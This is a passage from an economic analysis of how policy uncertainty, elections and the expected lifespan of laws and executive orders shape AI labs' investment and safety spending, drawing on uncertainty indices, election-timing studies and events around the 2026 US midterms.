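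The daily series is based only on newspapers and is far noisier. Baker, Bloom and Davis's daily *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for United States (USEPUINDXD)* was 195 on September 4, 2026, 710 on September 6, and 264 on September 8. The high readings fell on a Saturday, a Sunday and the Labor Day holiday. Newspapers may have printed less on those days, so that a few matching articles had a large effect. The change in the index from the day before an AI announcement to the day after may therefore be a poor measure of whether the announcement increased uncertainty.

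Two estimates from 2026 measure the economic effect of the recent uncertainty. The first, by Andersson and colleagues, covers the euro area. They chose ten episodes in which they thought outside events had clearly raised the policy uncertainty index, including the Brexit referendum and the snap French elections of 2024, and required their model to attribute most of the index's movement in those episodes to uncertainty. In their model, a typical uncertainty shock lowers business investment by 1.2% and household consumption by 0.4%. They estimate that uncertainty reduced the area's economic growth by about 0.4 percentage points between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026.

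Some of the ten episodes are awkward choices because they affected firms in ways unrelated to policy uncertainty. The outbreak of COVID-19 closed factories, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted energy supplies. The model allows for separate shocks to supply and demand, but it may not remove all of these effects. A second method, which identifies uncertainty shocks from jumps in the gold price, gives a larger fall in investment of roughly 2%.

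The consultancy Oxford Economics made a wider estimate for the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business association. ICC's *The cost of policy uncertainty on investment* (2026) estimates that ten major economies lost $202 billion of investment in 2025, including $74 billion in the United States. For 2026, it projects that investment will fall 2.7% if uncertainty rises further everywhere and grow 1.8% if policy becomes clearer. The "lost" investment is the gap between what firms spent and what a model predicts they would have spent without the surge in uncertainty, so the figure depends heavily on the model. ICC also uses the results to argue for predictable policy, and a large figure helps its case. Still, the estimate is in the same direction as the ECB's, and the ECB has less to gain from such a result.

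### An index of uncertainty about AI

In *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty*, Reyes (2026) adapted the newspaper method to AI. He started with about 34,000 articles that a news database filed under artificial intelligence. He kept those that came from twenty American, British and European outlets and contained terms for AI, for the economy and for uncertainty. He then scaled and averaged the counts much as Baker and colleagues did, with 2016–2022 as the base period.

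The resulting AI Uncertainty index rose sharply in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and in October 2023, when Biden signed his executive order on AI. It rose again in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Reyes checked the articles behind these increases and attributes the last one to DeepSeek. But Trump also revoked Biden's order that month, and a monthly index can't separate the effects of the two events.

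The AI index is only weakly correlated with the older measures: 0.2 with the EPU index and −0.1 with a standard measure of expected share price swings. When the pandemic began in 2020, the older measures jumped but the AI index hardly moved. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the AI index climbed while the others stayed fairly low.

The effects of AI uncertainty are hard to estimate because the same event often brings both good news and doubt. A powerful new model may lead investors to expect higher profits and also make them less sure which companies will earn them. Reyes therefore measured all coverage of AI and the economy, whether or not it mentioned uncertainty, and removed the part of his index that moved with that coverage. This left 1% of the index's original variation, so his main results rest on small changes in how often journalists use words like "risk" and "unpredictable"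 when they write about AI and the economy.

In August 2026 Reyes published an update, *Uncertainty*, in which he used this remaining variation only in months with a separately dated AI event, such as a model release or a regulatory action. The estimated effects of a typical shock depend a good deal on the method:

| How Reyes identified a shock | Share prices | Wages | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
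| Months when the index was in its top 5% | Up about 0.6% | Almost no change | Down less than 0.1% |
| Uncertainty separated from general AI news | Down about 1.1% | Down about 0.1%, later nearly 0.2% | Down nearly 0.2% |
| The same, but only in months with a dated AI event | Down about 0.3% | Down about 0.1% | Down nearly 0.2% |

Hours fall in every row, but share prices rise or fall depending on the method, so the effect on prices is still in doubt. Employment and industrial production changed little once Reyes separated uncertainty from general AI news. The sample covers only 112 months and includes the pandemic.

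Reyes does not think the main explanation is that firms postpone hiring or investment. He suggests that workers who fear automation accept lower pay, and that firms cut hours before jobs because hiring and training are expensive. He also points out that an election result or a regulator's ruling reduces uncertainty at an identifiable moment, whereas each advance in AI may raise new questions. Uncertainty about AI therefore gives firms less reason to wait than an election does.

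The UK's Economic Statistics Centre of Excellence (ESCoE) describes its *AI Uncertainty Index* as a measure of uncertainty about AI's potential economic effects. Regulation is only one part of this. An article about whether chatbots will replace accountants would count, but one about whether Congress will override a state's AI law would count only if it also mentioned something like jobs or growth.

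Measuring uncertainty about AI rules would require a narrower search. There are precedents for this. *Economic Policy Uncertainty Indices*, a guide to the published series, lists an index for climate policy, and the financial regulation index has at least some link to investment. Researchers could build an AI version by adding terms such as "frontier model" and "AI safety" to the EPU index's three groups. They would find few articles from before 2023, and would have to update the terms as the language of AI policy changed.

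### From newspaper counts to safety spending

Even a well-made index of AI rules would have a serious weakness for a lab's planning, because it would be high whenever journalists wrote about uncertainty, whether the rules were likely to tighten or loosen. The AI index rose when Biden signed his order, which placed new demands on labs. The EPU index more than doubled between October 2024 and February 2025, as power passed to Trump, who revoked that order.

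The same rise in uncertainty can delay a safeguard or leave the lab's plans unchanged, depending on whether strict rules have become less likely or more likely. In the earlier example of the secure facility, the lab should build immediately only if it puts the chance of strict rules above about 89%. If a new poll lowers that chance from 95% to 50%, the lab should wait instead of building. If the poll raises it from 5% to 50%, the lab should still wait, as it was already going to.

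The studies also track total investment, jobs, wages and share prices, and none links an index to what firms spend on safety. Total investment and safety spending could move in opposite directions. A bank that expects new rules but doesn't know the details may postpone a new branch and hire more compliance staff. A lab might similarly delay a data centre and hire more people to test its models. To find out whether labs do this, researchers would need regular figures from them for safety staff, outside testing and security, separate from the rest of their research budgets.

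### The boom in AI investment

AI companies have been investing heavily during record policy uncertainty. ICC reports that the AI boom partly hid the damage that uncertainty did to US investment in 2025. If uncertainty makes firms wait, it seems odd that firms with some of the least predictable prospects are spending so much.

Investment may have grown and still been lower than it would have been in a calmer year, but the same could be said of any boom, so this is weak support for the theory. Bernanke's rule gives a better explanation because it takes into account what a firm loses by waiting. A lab that waits a year to build a data centre may fall a generation of models behind its rivals. Uncertainty also deters investment only if it is about something that could make the investment a mistake. According to ICC, volatile trade policy caused most of the 2025 surge in uncertainty. A tariff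 may make a data centre more expensive, but it is unlikely to make the building useless.

Andersson and colleagues found that spending on machinery and equipment falls after an uncertainty shock, while spending on intellectual property, such as software and research, falls much less. A firm that interrupts its research can lose knowledge it has built up, and it usually pays for research from its own funds or from shareholders, so research suffers less when banks tighten credit. Research can also reveal what a project will cost, which gives the firm a reason to start early. This helps to explain why labs keep training and studying models in uncertain times. It explains less about their spending on data centres, the kind of physical investment that uncertainty usually delays.

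The boom is therefore compatible with the theory, but it is a poor guide to safety spending. Competition increases what a lab loses by delaying a data centre and may reduce what it loses by delaying a safeguard, because customers are likely to notice a slow or outdated model sooner than a missing test. A lab could therefore rush to build a data centre but wait until after an election to pay for securing it.

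## How firms time decisions around elections

A newspaper index of uncertainty can rise because of an election, a war or a bank failure, and a firm that cuts spending at the same time may be reacting to any of them. The effect of elections is easier to isolate because most fall on dates known years in advance. Economists have used those dates to estimate the amount of investment that firms postpone before a vote. Their results are the closest thing to evidence on what an AI lab might do with a safeguard it can't resell.

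### Why election dates help to identify cause

A recession can both turn voters against a government and reduce investment, so comparing politically turbulent years with calm ones has the same weakness as comparing high and low readings of the newspaper index. But when the law sets elections for every fourth November, they fall in both good and bad years, so the effects of the economy should mostly cancel out over many elections.

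Countries also vote at different times, so firms in countries without an election can serve as a comparison. If investment falls by 10% in countries about to vote and by 4% elsewhere, the 4% probably has a global cause, such as higher interest rates, and the election accounts for the other six percentage points.

The method has some weaknesses. Many prime ministers can choose the election date and tend to pick a time when the economy is doing well, although this would hide a fall in investment rather than create one. Governments also try to stimulate the economy before a vote, and their spending could crowd out private projects. Investment would then fall because of politically motivated spending rather than uncertainty.

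### How much investment falls

Julio and Yook (2013) note in *Policy Uncertainty, Irreversibility, and Cross-Border Flows of Capital* that their 2012 study of 48 countries found firms invested 4.8% less on average around national elections. That is about two and a half weeks of a firm's investment in an ordinary year, so most investment goes ahead even around elections.

Elections for US governors offer a closer comparison, because at least two states hold one every year while firms in the other states have the same president, interest rates and federal taxes. *Political Uncertainty and Investment* (Jens, 2017) found that investment falls by 5% before these elections, and by up to 15% among firms that are particularly exposed to politics. Tulane University's *The cost of political uncertainty* gives the sample as 8,200 firms between 1984 and 2008 and puts the deferred investment at nearly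 $108 billion. It links the 15% to close races rather than exposed firms, but the paper's abstract is the more reliable source.

A close race leaves more doubt about the winner, so it should have a larger effect on investment. But close races tend to coincide with economic downturns. Jens therefore used term limits as an *instrument*, something that affects how close the race is but has no other connection with investment. A governor who has reached the limit can't stand again, whatever the state of the economy, and a race without an incumbent is usually closer. This method gave an estimated effect more than twice as large as an ordinary regression did.

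It is a little surprising that the effect is smaller in downturns. Perhaps firms have already cut so much that they have little left to postpone. Term limits are an imperfect instrument, because governors may govern differently in their final term, and firms could respond to that.

Jens also found that firms delay issuing the shares and debt that would pay for investments. This supports the idea that they are postponing projects, because a firm that had run out of projects would have no fundraising to delay.

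### Whether the investment comes back

If firms are only waiting for news, they should catch up on investment after the vote. According to Tulane University, investment typically recovers in the following quarters, making up most, but not all, of the reduction. Jens found that the rebound depends on whether the incumbent wins. That makes sense if firms already know how a re-elected governor behaves but need longer to learn what a new one will do.

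Nathan Falk and Cameron Shelton got a different result for manufacturers. According to the American Economic Association's *Politically risky business* (2019), they measured uncertainty in governors' races, starting with those that were open because of term limits, deaths or other events unrelated to business. They then adjusted for how far apart the two parties were in each state, judging by the votes of its members of Congress, because a close race matters little if both candidates would do the same thing. Doubling policy uncertainty reduced manufacturing investment by about 2.5% in a typical state. Investment rose in neighbouring states, and the state holding the election did not significantly recover what it had lost.

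Falk and Shelton's example is Louisiana, which had attracted film studios with tax credits. When the credits became an issue in the 2015 race for governor, executives at Disney/ABC decided to film elsewhere.

A lab choosing a site for a data centre is in much the same position as a manufacturer, and a state that deters it may not get it back. Safety policies are different because they usually cover a whole company, so a lab can't move one to another state. The American Economic Association similarly says that firms may have to wait around national elections because moving a project abroad costs far more than moving it to another state, so the slowdown may be only temporary.

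### Investment abroad, and investment that is easy to reverse

Julio and Yook (2013) studied how much US companies invested in their foreign businesses around 184 national elections in 45 countries between 1994 and mid-2010. Nearly half of the elections changed the ruling party. In the quarter before a country voted, direct investment from the United States was about 12% lower than usual. The fall was 11.2% after controlling for growth, exchange rates, trade and other influences, and it was similar in countries where the law fixes the election date.

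The fall was larger when the race was close and in countries with less stable politics, where a new government is more likely to reverse its predecessor's policies. It was smaller in rich countries. For AI rules, the likelihood of reversal may matter more than a country's wealth. The United States is rich and has old institutions, but its presidents have made much of its AI policy by executive order, which a successor can revoke in a day.

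Julio and Yook's most useful result is that purchases of foreign shares and bonds did not change significantly before elections, while direct investment, such as a stake in a factory, fell. Both depend on how well the country's economy is doing, so both should have fallen if governments were depressing private investment by manipulating the economy before a vote. But an investor can sell a bond far more easily than part of a factory, so the pattern fits the option value of waiting, which exists only when a decision is hard to reverse. The evidence isn't conclusive, because purchases of shares and bonds vary more from month to month, which could hide a small effect.

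The same companies also invested less abroad in the quarter before US elections, and their investment returned to normal afterwards. This case is closer to that of the leading AI labs, most of which are American, but the evidence is weaker because all the money in the sample came from the United States. A US election therefore affected all of it at once and left no comparison group. A study of how a presidential election affects American labs would have the same problem.

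### Listings and mergers

Going public through an initial public offering (IPO) is another decision that is hard to undo. Çolak, Durnev and Qian (2017), in *Political Uncertainty and IPO Activity*, compared US states about to elect a governor with neighbouring states that were not. Fewer companies from the states with elections went public. The effect was stronger for companies that depended on government contracts, and companies that listed in election years got lower prices for their shares. A company can therefore have a financial reason to avoid listing in an election year even if it doesn't care who wins.

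*Does Policy Uncertainty Affect Mergers and Acquisitions?* (Bonaime, Gulen and Ion, 2018) uses the newspaper index of policy uncertainty rather than election dates. It finds that firms made fewer deals when uncertainty was high, especially deals that would be hard to reverse. The link was weaker when competition made delay impossible. A lab that fears a rival will launch a model first may also be unable to delay, so elections may affect its product decisions less than its spending on buildings.

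### What AI labs have tied to an election

The clearest case is OpenAI's decision in March 2024 to preview Voice Engine, a tool that could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording, without releasing it widely. OpenAI said in its announcement that the risks of imitated voices were a particular concern in an election year. This is much better evidence than a coincidence of dates because the company itself gave the election as a reason.

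OpenAI's video generator, Sora, is a weaker example of a release timed around an election. The company showed it in February 2024 and released it that December, a month after the presidential election. In March, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said OpenAI would not release anything unless it was confident about the effect on elections. But in October, Kevin Weil, the chief product officer, said the company had not yet released Sora because it needed to improve the model, deal with impersonation and other safety problems, and find more computing power. The election may have contributed to the delay, but the release date alone isn't enough to show that it did.

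In both cases, OpenAI said it was worried that people might use the tools to deceive voters. It was not waiting to learn who would govern or what the rules would be. An election made the company more cautious about a release, whereas the investment studies suggest that firms would delay spending. Any count of delays around elections needs to separate these two effects.

Anthropic's 2026 stock market listing looks at first like the pattern that Jens found. In early September, a Reuters report in Gulf Times, *Anthropic IPO launch said to shift towards mid-October* (2026), said that the company expected to complete the listing days before the November midterm elections, later than it had previously planned. But Anthropic filed its public prospectus on October 26, eight days before the vote, and its shares began trading on November 19, sixteen days after it.

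Nobody in these reports cites the election as the reason for the timing of Anthropic's listing. Reuters mentioned a $15 billion credit facility that Anthropic wanted to finalise and noted that companies often reschedule their listings. Primack (2026), in *Anthropic files for its IPO*, attributed the filing to the need for capital, since AI companies' spending was outpacing their revenue. By the second half of October, Anthropic's was the only large technology listing left on the calendar, which KSL's *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others* (2026) attributed to investors' nerves about AI shares.

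The election did affect Anthropic's listing afterwards, through the share prices of other companies. Technology shares fell sharply in the two days after the result, and potential investors told Reuters they doubted the company could keep to its timetable (Reuters, 2026, *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say*). They also wanted a lower valuation and worried about quarterly losses and slowing revenue growth. Anthropic went ahead in the week Reuters had earlier reported it was planning to list. It sold its shares at $83, above the expected range (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share*), and raised a record $81.3 billion. The shares rose 17% on their first day, even though US share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

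This is one company, but it is a contrary case. A firm that needs money badly enough will list two weeks after an election that unsettled the market. The theory allows for this because waiting also has drawbacks. We can infer little from the listing about how Anthropic treats its safety commitments.

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence five weeks before the midterms. The timing is poor evidence of the labs' motives, because the president may have chosen the date for electoral reasons.

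### The sell-off after the November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress and several governorships on Tuesday, November 3. The Dow Jones index gained 3% the next day, its best performance after a midterm election in 44 years, according to Gioino's *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (2026). NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) attributed the rise in share prices to relief that control of Congress was settled.

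The market turned on Thursday, when the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell by 5.5%, its worst day since April 2025. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026), another Reuters report, gives the $2.5 trillion loss for the Nasdaq 100, a narrower index of large companies, which fell by 6.4%. A CNN report, KSL's *Massive tech sell-off wipes $2.5 trillion from the stock market*, gives the same figure for the Composite. The Composite includes every company in the Nasdaq 100, so the figure can hardly be exact for both. Fortune's figure of about $3 trillion is for all US shares during the afternoon. "$2.5 trillion off technology shares" is a fair summary if the figure is treated as approximate.

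Both reports name data centres as the main worry. The governor-elect of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, had campaigned for a temporary halt to building them, and several of the largest AI companies are investing in the state. Voters across the country also passed most of the 41 ballot measures on slowing such construction. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk around 30% of the data centre capacity the US is expected to add in 2028.

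The election was not the only thing that moved prices that week:

- AI shares had been falling since early October. The Composite was nearly 12% below its October 6 record by Thursday evening, but working back through the two days' changes puts it about 8% below the record before any votes were counted.
- Higher interest rates had made it harder for smaller data centre companies to borrow, and investors already doubted that the huge sums going into AI would pay off.
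- The chip company Qualcomm missed its forecasts on Wednesday and blamed expensive memory chips for weaker sales. Intel had given a similar warning the week before.
- Oil fell by more than 8% on Wednesday, which helped that day's rally, and rose again on Thursday.
- Asian markets dropped overnight, with South Korea's main index down more than 5%. This was partly a reaction to Wednesday's falls in US data centre shares, so it isn't fully separate from the election.

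The delay makes the cause harder to identify. Investors knew the main results on Wednesday, when the indexes rose. But some of the shares most exposed to data centres fell that day. The power company Vistra lost 14%, and Vertiv, which makes data centre equipment, lost 13%. Amazon, Meta and Google rose because some investors thought building restrictions would save these companies money. On Thursday investors gave up that idea and sold those shares too. The election probably mattered, but nobody can say how much of the $2.5 trillion was due to it. Keith Lerner, chief investment officer at Truist Advisory Services, thought the week's moves were mostly a knee-jerk reaction.

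### Why the fall is not evidence about safety policy

Share prices reflect the profits that investors expect. If a state refuses permits for data centres, chipmakers sell fewer chips, but no lab has to run a test or withhold a model. Thursday's losses fit a worry about permits much better than a fear of safety rules. The chipmakers AMD and Nvidia fell by 17% and 9%, while Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind and would have to comply with any rules for advanced models, fell by 2.2%. SpaceX, which owns xAI, also fell by 9%, but it builds rockets as well. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares at the time.

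Even a fall in a lab's share price caused by safety rules would be hard to interpret. A strict testing law might cost a large lab money but also keep out smaller rivals, so its shares could rise or fall. Investors also could not tell from the price whether the lab intended to comply.

A fall in share prices may not reduce investment much either. Before Thursday's losses, *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) reported that analysts expected AI capital spending to stay strong in 2027. The analysts may have changed their minds since, but Anthropic's successful sale two weeks later suggests that money for AI was still available.

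### From factories to safeguards

The studies of elections are mostly about investments in factories, equipment and company stakes. Applying them to safety requires knowing which safety measures resemble these investments. The entries below are rough judgements and would differ from lab to lab.

| Safety measure | Money the lab can't get back | Time needed to stop | Time needed to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
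| Secure facility for model weights | Most of the building cost | Months | A year or more |
| In-house testing team | Cost of hiring and training | Weeks | Months or years |
| Contract with an outside tester | Little | The notice period | Weeks or months |
| Filters that block dangerous requests | Cost of developing them | A day | A day, if kept up to date |
| Computing time set aside for safety research | Almost none | A day | A day |
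| Published promise to withhold a risky model | None | A day | A day, unless the model is already out |

Only the secure facility closely resembles a factory. The testing team partly resembles one, because a lab that dismisses its experts may be unable to hire them back. For the other measures, the closest match in Julio and Yook's study is bond purchases, which did not fall before elections.

The 5% fall in investment therefore applies to only part of a lab's safety budget. If a lab spends a fifth of that budget on buildings and equipment it can't resell, a 5% fall in that part before an election would reduce the total by 1%. Even the 15% fall that Jens found for exposed firms would reduce it by 3%. Nobody outside the lab would notice a change of that size, and it would be smaller than the effect of losing one senior researcher or bringing one model launch forward.

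Firms often invest in large, infrequent projects, so an average fall of only 5% could mean that most firms carry on as planned while a few postpone a large project. Jens gives the example of a firm that starts building six months late. That makes little difference to a factory that will run for decades, but it could be serious for a lab, which might release a new model in those six months and keep its weights in a less secure place.

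An upcoming election gives a lab little reason to delay safety measures that it can stop in a day, but what it has already spent on them gives it no reason to keep them afterwards. A secure building remains after a change of government and costs much less to run than it did to build, whereas a filter that annoys customers loses the lab sales every week and can be switched off in an afternoon. Researchers who look only for a dip in spending before elections would miss any weakening of such measures, because it would come afterwards and might not appear in the accounts.

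## How long laws and orders last, and how to forecast the life of an AI rule

After an election, whether a lab keeps a costly safeguard depends partly on whether the rule requiring it will stay in force. Political scientists' studies of executive orders, statutes and government programmes provide a starting point for estimating how long an AI rule might last.

### How survival analysis works

*Survival analysis* is a set of methods for studying how long things last. Medical researchers use it to follow patients after a treatment. The first step in applying it to policies is to count, for each year, how many were in force in January and how many of those were repealed or revoked by December. Dividing the second number by the first gives the *revocation rate*, the probability that a policy in force will be repealed or revoked that year. If 200 orders are in force and presidents revoke six of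 them, the rate is 3%.

The chance that an order lasts several years is the product of its chances of surviving each year. If 3% of the remaining orders end each year, 97% last one year, 94% last two and 78% last eight. Half are gone after about 23 years.

Many past orders are still in force, so their lifespans can't simply be averaged. If a study stops in 2020, an order signed in 2010 and still in force has lasted at least ten years, but its full lifespan is unknown. Leaving it out would make orders look shorter-lived than they are. Survival analysis counts it among the orders in force for each of those ten years and makes no assumption about when it will end.

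Researchers also study which orders are at greater risk of being revoked. Many use a Cox model, which compares the revocation rates of different kinds of policy at the same age. If the estimated risk for one kind is 20% lower, a yearly revocation rate of 3% becomes 2.4%, and the share lasting eight years rises from 78% to 82%. A large percentage difference in risk can therefore make only a small difference to a forecast.

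### Executive orders

Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (2017) covers the orders that US presidents issued and revoked between 1937 and 2013. Presidents revoked a quarter of them, according to unofficial reading notes on Knowt (*Thrower 2017 AJPS- To Revoke or Not Revoke*). The risk of revocation was 20% lower for orders issued under divided government, when the president's opponents control at least part of Congress. Thrower's explanation is that such orders tend to be moderate compromises. The risk was 30% lower for orders that rested on a recent statute.

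*Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) extended the data to January 2021, for a total of nearly 6,500 orders. Presidents never revoked 74% of the non-ceremonial orders, and revoked 11% during the next full presidential term. The probability of revocation in that term was about 4.5 percentage points higher when the next president came from the other party, and about three points higher when the order was issued under unified government.

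Lowande and Poznansky also found errors in Thrower's data, including 65 revocations credited to the wrong president. They report in their supplement that correcting the errors left her results much the same. But by adding or removing control variables, they could make divided government appear to protect orders, endanger them or have no effect. The estimates for disagreement between the president who signed the order and the sitting president held up best. A forecaster should therefore give more weight to who wins the White House than to which party controlled Congress when the order was signed.

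Many revocations have little to do with political conflict. In 1986 Reagan signed a single order that revoked more than 360 old ones, about 23% of all revocations in Thrower's data. The White House described them as obsolete or inactive. Lowande and Poznansky also found that most revocations were made by a president of the same party as the one who signed the order, and 29% were made by the same president.

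An order's content also matters. Lowande and Poznansky separated orders that release, move or assign government property or staff from those that mainly set rules or start a process. Presidents revoked 21% of the first kind and 30% of the second. Once a president has declassified a document, for instance, a successor gains little by revoking the order, because people have already read it. Most orders were of the first kind until the early 1950s, but only about one in five has been since Reagan. By this reasoning, an order to build a government laboratory for testing AI models should be less likely to be revoked than one that creates a task force or requires companies to file reports.

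A narrower study, *Between Two Fires*, covers 2,951 orders issued between 1955 and 2013, again excluding ceremonial ones. Presidents revoked 32.9% of these and substantially amended another 11.2%. The revocation rate averaged only 1.1% a year, but this adds up to about a third because the average order was in the data for about thirty years.

According to *Between Two Fires*, the odds of revocation are 86% lower when the current president faces a Congress controlled by the other party. This suggests that orders Trump might want to revoke would be safer in 2027 if Democrats control Congress, but Lowande and Poznansky found that such estimates depend on the choice of control variables. *Between Two Fires* also found that presidents were more likely to change long orders and orders that had attracted attention, and both descriptions fit Biden's 2023 order on AI.

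### Statutes and federal programmes

Congress seldom repeals a major law outright, so studies of statutes also look at amendments. Maltzman and Shipan's *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008) examines why some significant laws keep their original terms while Congress strengthens or weakens others soon after passing them. They argue that this depends partly on conditions at enactment, especially divided government and ideological distance between the House and the Senate. As Lowande and Poznansky summarise their theory, complex laws are more likely to change because nobody is sure how they will work, and divisive laws are easier for a future majority to reopen.

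A frontier AI law would probably be complex, because it would have to define which models it covers and what counts as an adequate test. An early amendment might only fix a definition that no longer fits the technology, so a forecaster should estimate the chance that Congress weakens the law separately from the chance that it amends it at all.

*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) tracks every federal domestic programme created between 1971 and 2003. Congress often restructured or ended these programmes and made large changes to their funding, although government programmes are commonly thought to last for ever. A programme was at greater risk when the parties' shares of seats in Congress were far from what they had been when it began.

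A statute may not protect a government testing body, because Congress can leave the body's legal duties untouched and cut its budget until it can test only a few models. Control of the presidency may not have to change for this to happen, since a midterm election can alter Congress enough to put the money in doubt. A study that counted only repeals would not count these cuts.

### Why average lifespans mislead

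These studies can follow only adopted policies, and governments mostly adopt policies with a good deal of support. Because of this selection, the average may include hundreds of uncontroversial laws that nobody has reason to repeal, so it can overstate how long a contested law will last.

Suppose Congress passes 100 laws. Ninety have broad support and a repeal rate of 1% a year, while ten are contested and have a rate of 10%. After eight years, about 87 of the 100 are still in force. But only 43% of the contested laws last that long, so giving one of them an 87% chance would be far too optimistic.

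The economist Zach Freitas-Groff reduced this problem by studying close votes. His abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), describes data on more than 800 state policies that went to close referendums in the United States since 1900. His method, *regression discontinuity*, compares policies that barely passed with policies that barely failed. A measure with 50.5% of the vote probably had about as much underlying support as one with 49.5%, so a later difference between the two groups likely comes from the result of the vote.

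Passing raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. That figure is the gap between narrow winners and narrow losers, not the share of policies that survived. For example, 80% of the narrow winners might be in force after 20 years, along with 40% of the narrow losers, some of which had passed at a later attempt. Freitas-Groff found similar persistence in legislation from Congress and in referendums abroad.

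In a simulation by Freitas-Groff, the effect of winning a vote was about a quarter lower after 100 years for policies with more than 55% support. Winning the first vote makes less difference for popular policies because they are likely to pass eventually anyway, not because they end sooner. A campaigner deciding whether to fight for an AI bill this year needs to know how much difference a win would make, while a lab deciding whether to build a test facility needs to know how likely the rule is to stay in force.

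Freitas-Groff attributes the persistence largely to a loss of public attention after the vote. Policies that few people cared about outside the campaign lasted longest. The result may therefore apply less to AI, which is likely to stay in the news. It is also weak evidence about executive orders, since a president can revoke one without a vote.

### A worked forecast

The following forecast is illustrative. A president signs an AI order, and the next eight years include two presidential elections, each with an even chance of bringing the other party to power. The order has a 3% chance of being revoked in an ordinary year and a 30% chance in the first year after a change of party.

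Six of the eight years are ordinary, and the chance of surviving all six is 0.97 multiplied by itself six times, or 0.833. In each of the two years that follow an election, the chance of surviving is the average of 0.97 and 0.70, which is 0.835. The chance of lasting all eight years is therefore

0.833 × 0.835 × 0.835 = 0.58.

The 58% is an average over the number of times power might change hands. The order has a 78% chance of surviving if the same party stays in power, 57% if power changes hands once, and 41% if it changes hands twice. The 41% is probably too low, because a second change would bring back the party that signed the order. If the risk rises only when the other party takes power, the overall chance is 62%.

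*Between Two Fires* gives an ordinary revocation rate of 1.1%, which is slightly too high for this purpose because it includes years after elections. It also reports that, in their first years as president, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders (2001), Obama revoked nine of Bush's (2009), and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's (2017). Clinton, Bush and Obama had signed roughly 930 orders in total, so the first-year rate was only about 5%.

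The revocation rate was much higher in the 2025 transition. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda in a single document. Biden had signed about 160 orders, so the first-year rate was probably at least 40%. A forecast based only on the older rate would have been far too low, but one transition isn't enough to tell whether mass revocation is now normal.

| Rate in an ordinary year | Rate in the first year after a change of party | Chance of lasting eight years |
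|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30% | 58% |
| 1.1% | 30% | 67% |
| 1.1% | 5% | 88% |
| 1.1% | 40% | 59% |
| 1.1% | 90% | 28% |

An estimate based on Lowande and Poznansky's figures falls within this range. If presidents revoke 11% of the remaining orders in each of two terms, 79% survive both. However, the study measured only the first term after an order, and the rate may differ in the next.

The 90% in the last row is for an order that the other party has promised to revoke. Such an order lasts about as long as its own party holds the White House. If the White House has a 30% chance of changing parties at each election, instead of 50%, the order's chance of lasting eight years rises from 28% to 49%. Biden's AI order was of this kind, and it lasted less than fifteen months.

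Cutting the ordinary rate from 3% to 1.1% raises the forecast by only nine points, whereas raising the first-year rate from 5% to 90% lowers it by sixty. A lab's policy staff would therefore learn more from reading the opposing party's platform than from a more precise estimate of the historical average.

### What Brookings expected before the 2024 election

Before the 2024 election, Brookings described what a second Trump term might mean for AI policy, and most of what it described can now be checked.

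| Forecast for a Trump victory | What followed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI order would go, as Trump had promised | Trump revoked it on his first day | Right |
| Mandatory safety reporting by developers of advanced models would end with it | The federal requirement lapsed | Right |
| Trump might favour voluntary commitments | Six companies signed the White House Accord in September 2026 | Right about the method, though the pledges were new |
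| Federal policy would still address extreme harms, with less attention to civil rights | The 2025 AI Action Plan supported testing for biological and cyber risks and wanted diversity removed from federal AI guidance | Mostly right |
| Export controls on chip technology would continue or tighten | The administration kept many controls but agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China | Partly wrong |

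This is a good record, but some of the forecasts were much easier than others. Trump had said publicly that he would revoke the order, and the end of mandatory reporting followed from that. The export control forecast extended a trend that had run through two administrations, and it was less accurate. Brookings also did not foresee that the administration would put export controls on an American lab's own models, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026. Analysts can predict repeals fairly well from party platforms, but it is much harder to foresee how a government will respond to a new capability.

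Brookings gave no probabilities, and a statement that Trump "might" favour something can hardly turn out wrong. A common way to grade numerical forecasts is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave the revocation a 90% chance would have scored 0.01, and one who said 50% would have scored 0.25. Forecasting sites and prediction markets can use this score because each question has a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer.

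### Forecasts for federal AI law in 2027

*What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) points out that, with Trump still president, the new Democratic majority in Congress can hold investigations, bargain over spending and block nominees as well as pass bills. Within a day, commentators disagreed about whether the new majority would produce an AI law.

*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) makes the most optimistic forecast, which is that Congress will pass a bill in the first few months of 2027 that is stronger than the FRONTIER Act, an existing House proposal, and overrides fewer state laws. The bill would set tough safety standards and require testing and government approval for the most powerful models. Hashim reasons that Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and so need only four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. Hashim also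 argues that the Republicans' defeat has weakened Trump's hold on his party, that political groups funded by the AI industry did badly, and that AI companies may soften their opposition because they expect a Democratic president after 2028. Hashim thinks Trump could sign such a bill but isn't certain he would.

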